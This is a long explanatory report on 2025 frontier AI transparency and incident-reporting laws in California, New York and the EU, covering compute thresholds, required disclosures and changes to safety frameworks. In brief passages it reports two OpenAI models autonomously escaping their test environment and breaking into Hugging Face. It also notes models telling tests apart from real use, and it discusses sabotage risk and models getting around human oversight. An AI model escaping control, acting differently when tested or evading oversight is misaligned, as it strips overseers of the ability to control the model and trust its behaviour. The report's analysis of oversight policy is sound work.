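# Frontier AI transparency and incident-reporting laws of 2025: are they worth having whether AI progress speeds up or levels off?

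## The three laws and the question of whether they suit any pace of progress

In 2025, California, New York and the European Union adopted rules on what companies building the most capable AI models disclose about severe risks and when they report serious incidents to public authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) are statutes. The EU measure is a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Supporters argue that disclosure costs so little, and the information is so useful, that the rules are worth having whether AI progress speeds up or levels off.

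### What developers know and governments do not

The rules concern general-purpose AI models, also known as foundation models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes these as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as summarising text, producing images or writing code. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are frontier AI developers. Few organisations can train frontier models, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and specialist labour. Specialists measure the size of this effort by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train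 a model. Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A developer knows more about its models than any government does, partly because of how they are made. A model acquires its abilities in training, when an algorithm adjusts the connections between its processing units to reduce mistakes, rather than from programmers writing them line by line. People learn what the model can do largely by testing it, and the developer tests it first, sometimes while its own staff are already using it. Bengio and colleagues add that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that developers have incentives to withhold important information.

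Before the laws, developers voluntarily disclosed fairly little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on their public disclosures. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers do to reduce them and 15% for the effects of the models once in use. Outside researchers could not easily obtain the missing information, since companies' terms of service often prohibited safety research on their models. The index relies on reports that the developers submitted and covers only public information, so it is a weaker guide to what officials may have learned in private.

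Officials did not always seem to learn much in private either. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting autonomously outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

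Developers also have limited knowledge of their models. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Developers who are required to publish can report only what they have found, including any errors.

### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

SB 53 succeeded a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to put safeguards in place before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely (the "kill switch") and hire independent auditors every year. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, penalties could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation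 and 30% for later ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of where the technology was heading. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. These demands are hard to satisfy together, because the state would have to act before the harm occurred, using evidence about a path that nobody could predict with confidence.

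Newsom gave the problem to a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill and made no forecast of its own. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it for the group, noted that experts disagreed on whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that partial evidence supported each view. They recommended policies that would generate evidence as the technology developed. The idea that disclosure suits any pace of progress draws heavily on that recommendation.

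The group's motto was "trust but verify". Trust meant relying on developers' expertise and having them publish their safety practices, their test results and the risks they had found. Verification meant giving other people the means to check, through legal protection for independent evaluators and for employees who report wrongdoing, and a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release. Bommasani and colleagues used historical examples to argue for verification. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful but publicly sowed doubt about it. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company kept calling such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. They concluded only that publication by an interested party is insufficient without an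 independent check.

SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Wiener introduced it in January 2025, and on 9 July he announced amendments that drew on the working group's recommendations and made it a transparency bill for the largest developers (Senator Scott Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). An earlier version, shown beside the final text in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that clause. The kill switch and the duties before training had already been dropped, and the maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation. The law kept whistleblower protections and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

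Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In a joint statement in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes describe the law only as a move towards the principles of their report.

The law centers on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from its developer's control (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess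 and limit these risks. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

### New York's rewrite and the European code

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version was closer to the bill that Newsom had vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing its text with the exact wording of California's law, and legislators negotiated some stricter terms back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the act on 19 December 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that President Trump had signed an executive order a week earlier aimed at overriding state AI laws, so both states' rules have been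 under federal pressure from early on.

New York's law will apply in the amended form that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, by the law firm Cooley, compares that version with the original and with California's SB 53. The amendments removed the annual audit, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the special protections for whistleblowers, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended act keeps a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and adds a supervisory office, with power to make further rules, inside the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 no developer had yet been required to comply with it, and any evidence of how such a state law works in practice came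 from California.

The European arrangement has two layers, of which the AI Act is the binding one. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The EU's list of risks is wider than California's. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mentions harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as cybersecurity and loss of human control.

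The voluntary layer is the general-purpose AI code of practice of July 2025, which sets out practical steps for meeting Articles 53 and 55. A company that signs the code and follows it can point to that as a way of showing compliance. A company that declines to sign owes the same duties and must show compliance by other means. (The EU also has a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, with more than 180 signatories, and press reports sometimes refer to it simply as the transparency code.)

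The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them against providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

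| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | AI Act and code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York; universities exempt | All providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
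| **What is published** | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report for each new model | Same documents | Summary of training content; under the code, summaries of safety framework and model report where needed to manage systemic risk |
| **What is reported** | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours; same summaries; ownership statement | Serious incidents, without undue delay; under the code, safety framework and model reports |
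| **Who enforces** | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Office in the Department of Financial Services oversees; up to $1 million, then $3 million | AI Office; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

California's entry in the table may change. On 18 September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems acting outside their developers' control, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the kill switch he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 November, his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Neither the executive order nor the plan is a statute, however. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reviewed the state's legislation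 the day before that announcement and concluded that SB 53 was still the only law in force that placed safety duties of this kind on frontier developers.

### The evidence dilemma

A problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma underlies all these rules. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about the resulting risks accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may lock in ineffective rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is worst for the risks with the least evidence, which Bommasani and colleagues say include large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They found that some experts thought such harms were decades away, while others thought they could arise within months.

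Disclosure is supposed to ease the dilemma because it commits a government to relatively little. Lawmakers can require a developer to publish its test results before they know whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Alarming results would give them grounds for stricter rules, while reassuring ones would give them grounds for leaving the industry alone, and they would not have imposed a useless technical safeguard in the meantime.

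The argument also depends on disclosure being inexpensive. Bommasani and colleagues argued that it would be, since companies already produce much of the information for their own purposes. They also argued that the industry could become more transparent with little or no harm to security, trade secrets or innovation, because its norms were still too immature for those goods to conflict with transparency. They stated this as a strong belief and gave no cost figures.

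Disclosure rules written early can become outdated. Every such law needs definitions, and the California Report warns about early design choices like these, using the internet as an example. The internet's first designers wrote its protocols for a small, trusted community, and the security flaws remained long after the network outgrew that community. A threshold of 10^26 operations could also become outdated if smaller models become as dangerous as the largest ones, a concern Newsom raised about SB 1047. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, although only the legislature can change them.

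Some scholars have a more basic worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish and everyone feels that something has happened, but nobody behaves differently. In response, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a concrete plan for analysing disclosures and basing decisions on them. SB 53 partly does this. It requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports and, from 2027, to give the legislature and the governor an annual anonymised summary, but its provisions on safety frameworks assign no official to read and assess the frameworks.

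### What it takes to suit any pace of progress

A trajectory-neutral measure has benefits that exceed its costs whether AI progress continues, accelerates or levels off. Levelling off, or a plateau, here means a lasting slowdown in the growth of the best models' capabilities, even if their use keeps spreading. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown or plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible between 2026 and 2030. A law that made sense on only one of those paths would depend on a forecast being right, and Newsom's working group had declined to bet on a forecast.

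The claim holds for the three measures if they meet two conditions, whether AI progress speeds up or levels off. First, their combined burden on companies and officials must be small. Second, the information they produce must lead someone, such as a regulator, a legislator, a customer or an engineer at a rival developer, to make a different decision. If the information changes no decision, even a law with a very small burden is not worth having by this standard.

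Each condition could hold at one pace of progress and fail at the other. If progress is fast, a report may describe a model that its developer has already replaced, and officials may lack the time or staff to respond. If progress stalls, companies may keep paying to produce reports that repeat earlier ones. The California legislature justified SB 53 partly by the need to track a rapidly evolving frontier, and that reason would weaken if progress leveled off. Its other main reason, prompt notice of dangerous incidents, depends more on how widely people use the models and how much they let the models do, and both could keep growing after capabilities stop improving.

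The two conditions are also in tension. Several developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to, and Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way of writing those voluntary commitments into law so that all competitors faced the same rules. Where companies were already doing this, the law adds little burden, but the public also learns little new from it. The legislature stated in the statute's opening findings that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. If so, the law is useful mostly for making the laggards report, disclosing information that used to stay inside companies, and holding developers to commitments they might otherwise abandon when they became inconvenient.

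A trajectory-neutral law is worth having whether AI progress speeds up or levels off, which is a stricter standard than being a good bet. A law that might avert a disaster under fast progress and would waste a modest sum on a plateau could well be worth passing, but it would not be trajectory-neutral, and its supporters should tell the public how likely they think each path is. AI progress was still fast in late 2026, so a plateau is still hypothetical, and evidence from the laws' first year can directly test the claim of neutrality only for continued progress.

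## Which developers and models are covered

A disclosure law produces information only about the companies and models it covers. Coverage under the California, New York and EU rules depends partly on training compute.

### California's test, step by step

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A specialised system, such as one trained only on biological data, could therefore fall outside the law however much computing its training took.

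A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a frontier model. The definition counts the computing power a developer intends to use as well as what it has already used, so a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a large enough training run, possibly months before release.

Finally, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, whether or not that revenue came from AI. A small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could therefore qualify immediately, while an independent start-up with an equally capable model might take years to reach the threshold. Legislators raised the revenue figure before passage to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis.

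How much a developer must publish depends on its revenue. With each new frontier model, a developer with revenue below $500 million must publish its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Only a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Smaller developers must still report incidents, but they have to publish very little about danger.

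New York's amended test uses the same two figures. A model counts if anyone develops, deploys or operates it even partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the version Governor Hochul first signed classified developers by their spending on computing. The amendments use revenue instead. Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)).

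Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk. The provider may try to rebut that presumption. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable, based on factors such as test results and the number of users. The EU has no revenue test, so a small company with a large enough model takes on the heavier duties.

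### How later training counts

After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. SB 53 counts the computation used in all these stages toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model.

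The rule matters more than it once did. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that the later stages used to take about 1% of a model's training compute, but that industry observers more recently estimated the share at 10% to 20%.

Further training after release can also require a new transparency report, if it produces a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Each large developer explains in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

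Some questions about what counts toward the computing total are still unsettled. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include computing spent on synthetic data (material that one model generates for another to learn from), whether to include failed runs that engineers restart from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning while people use it. SB 53 has no rule on any of these, but recital 111 of the AI Act does include synthetic data in the total.

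The gap in California's rule could matter a good deal for small models that companies derive from large ones. If a developer trims a frontier model and retrains it, the compute from the original training run seems to count, which makes the small model a frontier model too. If the developer instead trains a new small model on the large one's output, the large model's training compute may not count. One of two nearly identical products could then be a frontier model under the law while the other is not.

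### One large model does not bring in the smaller ones

A developer that qualifies because of one model does not have to report on its smaller models. SB 53's main duties apply to frontier models: the safety framework covers them, a transparency report accompanies the release of a new one, and the incident reports concern them. The statute encourages developers to report incidents involving other foundation models but does not require it.

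The whistleblower protections cover more models because they use a separate definition of catastrophic risk that refers to any foundation model. A safety employee at a frontier developer is therefore protected when warning the Attorney General about a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the company does not have to publish anything about that model.

| Developer under SB 53 | Duties for a model above 10^26 operations | Duties for a smaller model |
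|---|---|---|
| **Large frontier developer** | Safety framework; transparency report with risk assessments; incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | None of these; incident reports encouraged; whistleblower protections apply |
| **Other frontier developer** | Basic transparency report; incident reports | None of these; incident reports encouraged; whistleblower protections apply |
| **Developer with no frontier model** | Not applicable | None |

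The EU also attaches its heavier duties to individual models, but its lighter duties under Article 53 apply to providers of smaller general-purpose models as well.

### Why a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated

The exemption for smaller models matters because it can cover important ones. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

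In a post cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The figure is therefore close to the total that SB 53 counts.

"Most" allows for other models above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter under backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations and that several of its Opus models used less. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer, but SB 53 did not require it to publish a transparency report for every leading model it released in 2026. Anthropic could still publish such reports voluntarily.

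The disclosure also showed how hard it is for outsiders to check whether a model crosses the threshold. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, which would have put them well above it. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated how much computing went into Claude, and that the big laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

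Compute thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today, the California threshold, would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and would reach the European threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months.

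These dates depend heavily on the rate. With a threefold gain each year, the same fall would take about 25 months, and with a tenfold gain it would take 12. A general rate may also be wrong for any particular ability, including the dangerous ones the laws cover.

This matters because the danger comes from what a model can do. If a model trained with 10^26 operations could give expert help with a biological weapon, a model with the same ability trained a year later with a sixth as many operations would be just as dangerous. A report from the second developer would be useful even if officials already knew about the ability from the first developer's report, because the reports also cover what a developer does to limit the risk, and the second developer may do much less.

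A fixed threshold can still cover the newest models if developers use efficiency gains to build more capable models with ever larger training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the following few years to exceed any threshold drawn in 2025. They worried that an unchanged threshold would cover too many models and distract regulators from the most dangerous ones. Kaplan's disclosure is evidence of the opposite problem, a threshold that covers too few models, at least at one leading company.

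Training compute is also an incomplete measure of ability. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, does better on many tasks when given more computing time to answer, but SB 53 does not count that computing. A few months later, OpenAI's smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the company's "mini" models had probably not crossed 10^26 operations.

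Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without better pretraining. Radar Digital reports that in data Kaplan released, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. The test configurations differed, so the exact gaps are uncertain. SB 53 counts the computing used for reinforcement learning, but a developer could improve a model a lot this way and stay below the law's threshold.

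How well a threshold of 10^26 training operations works by itself therefore depends on how AI develops. It works well only if dangerous abilities keep requiring very large training runs, which is a forecast about the technology.

### What a plateau would do to coverage

If AI progress levelled off, the laws' coverage would depend largely on whether training kept getting more efficient. If it did, companies would have little reason to pay for runs above 10^26 operations, since a bigger run would gain them almost nothing. New models that meet the legal definition of a frontier model could become rare, while equally capable models spread below the threshold.

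If efficiency stalled too, the best abilities would still require more than 10^26 operations. Cheaper chips could then let more developers afford training runs of that size, and the law would apply to more companies. Their models would be very similar, so each additional report might contain less new information.

Revenue would spread across more companies as rivals caught up. A company earning $4 billion a year from a leading model must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. If ten unaffiliated companies with equally capable models earned $400 million each instead, total sales would be the same, but none of the ten would have to publish these documents because each would fall below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. If AI use kept growing, though, many of them might soon pass that threshold, which is not adjusted for inflation.

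The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that lawmakers may then need to pass another law.

### Updating the definitions or designating models

SB 53's remedy is a yearly review of its definitions by California's Department of Technology. The department must favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training begins and outsiders can verify. It must also align them with federal definitions where that serves the law's purposes. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's management of AI risk for years.

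The review is slow, however. A July 2025 version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law provides only for recommendations to the legislature. If legislators acted on a January 2027 recommendation on the same calendar as SB 53, the new definition would apply from January 2028. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a given ability would by then need a sixth of the computing it needed in January 2027.

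The review's aim is also a problem, because the department has to keep the definition of a frontier model matched to models at the frontier of AI development. As the frontier advances, that aim could justify raising the threshold and dropping models whose abilities were alarming a year earlier. If progress levels off, so many developers might be at the frontier that the term would exclude very few.

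Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their figures. A company arguing for more regulation of its own products deserves some credence. But on the sixfold estimate, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

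The EU has more flexible tools. The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and it can designate a single model that is dangerous despite being small. But officials must first learn about such a model and build a case. That takes expertise, and the EU's model evaluation unit is small.

It is less clear that New York's oversight office could use its rulemaking power to change the thresholds. The plan that California's governor released in November 2026 recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopted them, the 10^26 threshold would matter less.

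### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company. Such a law might apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development or on computing. They point out that American law already regulates finance and insurance this way, where risky products change quickly. They also argue that some of the risk comes from how a company behaves, such as how it protects its algorithmic secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff.

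A spending test would largely solve the problem that Kaplan's disclosure exposed. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Almost any spending test would cover the company, and lawmakers could then require reports on all of its capable models, regardless of how much compute each one took to train.

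SB 53 already tests companies by revenue, but only those that have first crossed the compute threshold, and the resulting duties cover only their frontier models. A proposed California initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would use a broader test. Alongside 10^26 operations, it lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending and more than 500 AI employees.

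Company tests also have weaknesses. Someone has to decide what counts as AI research spending, and private companies do not normally publish that figure. Spending figures can also become outdated. Most importantly, a test aimed at large developers would miss a small one that reached a dangerous ability cheaply. Such developers would become more common if efficiency kept improving, especially during a plateau that gave them time to catch up.

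### The case for keeping a simple threshold

A compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the size of a training run, and so whether the law applies, before starting it. A test based on dangerous abilities couldn't be applied until somebody had trained and tested the model, and the law is partly meant to make developers disclose those test results. Ball and Ramakrishnan, despite their criticism, concede that nobody has found another property of models that works better as a trigger. They add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous.

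A high threshold also spares small companies. Supporters quoted in a California Legislature analysis said SB 53 would apply only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train the most advanced models. Lowering the threshold would weaken that assurance, although the revenue test could still exempt small developers from the heavier duties.

These advantages justify using a compute threshold to decide which companies the law covers, but they are a much weaker reason to use it to decide which of a large developer's models need a report, since that developer already has a safety framework and staff to apply it. The legislature could keep the 10^26 test for companies and extend the reporting duties to every highly capable general-purpose model that a large frontier developer releases. Developers would have to write more reports, and someone would have to define "highly capable",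 perhaps with a lower compute figure. The law would still not cover small developers with dangerous models, and reaching them would take something closer to the EU's power to designate models.

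## What developers must publish and what it reveals

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and a transparency report, and it specifies the subjects they must cover. It mostly lets the company decide how much detail to give and what standard of safety to meet.

### The framework binds a company to its own text

The statute, which AGORA reproduces in full, lists ten topics for the framework. A developer must describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards after assessing a model, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers set in training that are needed to run the model) and its response to critical safety incidents.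 The framework must explain how the developer draws on national and international standards, how its internal governance makes sure staff follow the framework, and when it updates the document. Finally, it must address risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The developer only has to describe its approach to each topic. A company could probably comply by writing that it decides case by case whether to bring in outside assessors.

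The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework, so a promise in the framework to test every model for a particular danger becomes a legal duty, with civil penalties for breaking it. The law also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

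But the company can also change the framework without any official's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer therefore can't simply ignore an inconvenient promise, but it can remove the promise if it explains why.

### What appears with a new model and what stays private

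A large developer's transparency report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer must publish the report before or when it releases the model, so outsiders may first read about the risks on the day customers get access. It can include this material in a system card, the long technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

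A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, because the duty begins when it makes the model available to others. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for testing does not count. For internal use, a large developer instead sends Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The public may therefore learn nothing official about a powerful model while its developer is using it to write code or run experiments.

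Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These descriptions give readers some idea of how much is missing. But the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments, and a company that leaves evidence out of a summary does not have to explain the omission, because it is not a redaction.

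The EU code gives the regulator more information than California's statute does. Signatories submit their model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where managing systemic risk requires it. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the text changed. California's statute does not require developers to routinely send any official the unredacted framework or the full assessment of a model. A European official could therefore know much more than a Californian one about the same model, while the public in both places reads much the same summary.

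### What companies already published

Most of the leading companies had safety frameworks before the laws, so the laws did little to bring these documents about. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to develop and publish such frameworks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework.

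California's law added duties to follow the framework and justify changes to it, rules on redaction, and private summaries about internal use. It also made it harder for developers to stop publishing. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that under the law companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", as Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*.

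Voluntary disclosure was an unstable alternative to legal requirements. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the index's first edition, in October 2023, used public information to score 10 companies on 100 indicators. Transparency improved and then declined across the three editions, according to Zhu. The third edition appeared in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it describes the situation the law was meant to change. If the decline had continued, even a law that only kept disclosure steady would have had some value. The index also covers subjects that SB 53 mostly leaves out, such as the data and labour behind a model, so a company could obey the law in full and still score badly.

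### One company's documents in 2026

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a framework for SB 53, releasing its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) lists the framework's main subjects as cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy alongside the framework, which had reached version 2 by July 2026.

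Version 2 shows the tiers into which Anthropic sorts each risk and how often it has changed them. According to the changelog, which Zhu reproduces, the company revised the tiers in all four main risk categories in March. In June it revised its thresholds for the production of new chemical and biological weapons and for automated research and development, meaning AI that does the work of AI researchers. It revised the research threshold again on 24 July, less than seven weeks later. It also added early tiers for harmful manipulation, a risk on the EU's list but not in California's definition, which suggests that Anthropic wrote the document with both laws in mind.

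It is much harder to learn whether the thresholds became stricter or looser. Anthropic explains the changes with phrases such as "to better reflect the underlying threat model". By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the framework, so readers could not compare the versions.

Some of the text is also vaguer than what came before it. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy described planned security audits, which Anthropic expected to include sample-based checks of its controls and periodic tests by well-known outside experts. Anthropic dropped that passage when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The nearest equivalent in the Frontier Compliance Framework is a statement that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed, which a company could do with much less work.

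Anthropic's reports on individual models contain more new information. In February 2026 it published a partly redacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the unredacted version and judged that it mostly presented its evidence clearly. SB 53 requires only summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, so Anthropic exceeded the law's minimum by publishing a separate report on this one risk.

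Anthropic's account of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows both the value and the limits of this kind of publication. The model was a large jump in capability, and outsiders wanted to know whether AI systems had helped to produce it. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic wrote that it had interviewed the people involved and that the gains it could identify came from human research. This bears directly on how fast AI may develop, and only the company could have told the public. But Anthropic would not describe the advance itself, so readers could not check the claim. It called the interviews its most direct evidence and also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

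### What a study of 710 commitments found

Most comparisons of safety frameworks score the current text. The most thorough, by Stelling and colleagues, measures twelve companies against 65 criteria. Zhu instead compared successive versions to find out how often companies change their promises and whether they tell anyone.

Zhu collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks, and the accompanying changelogs and announcements, then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what happens after a bad result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would know that this specific commitment had changed, and in which direction.

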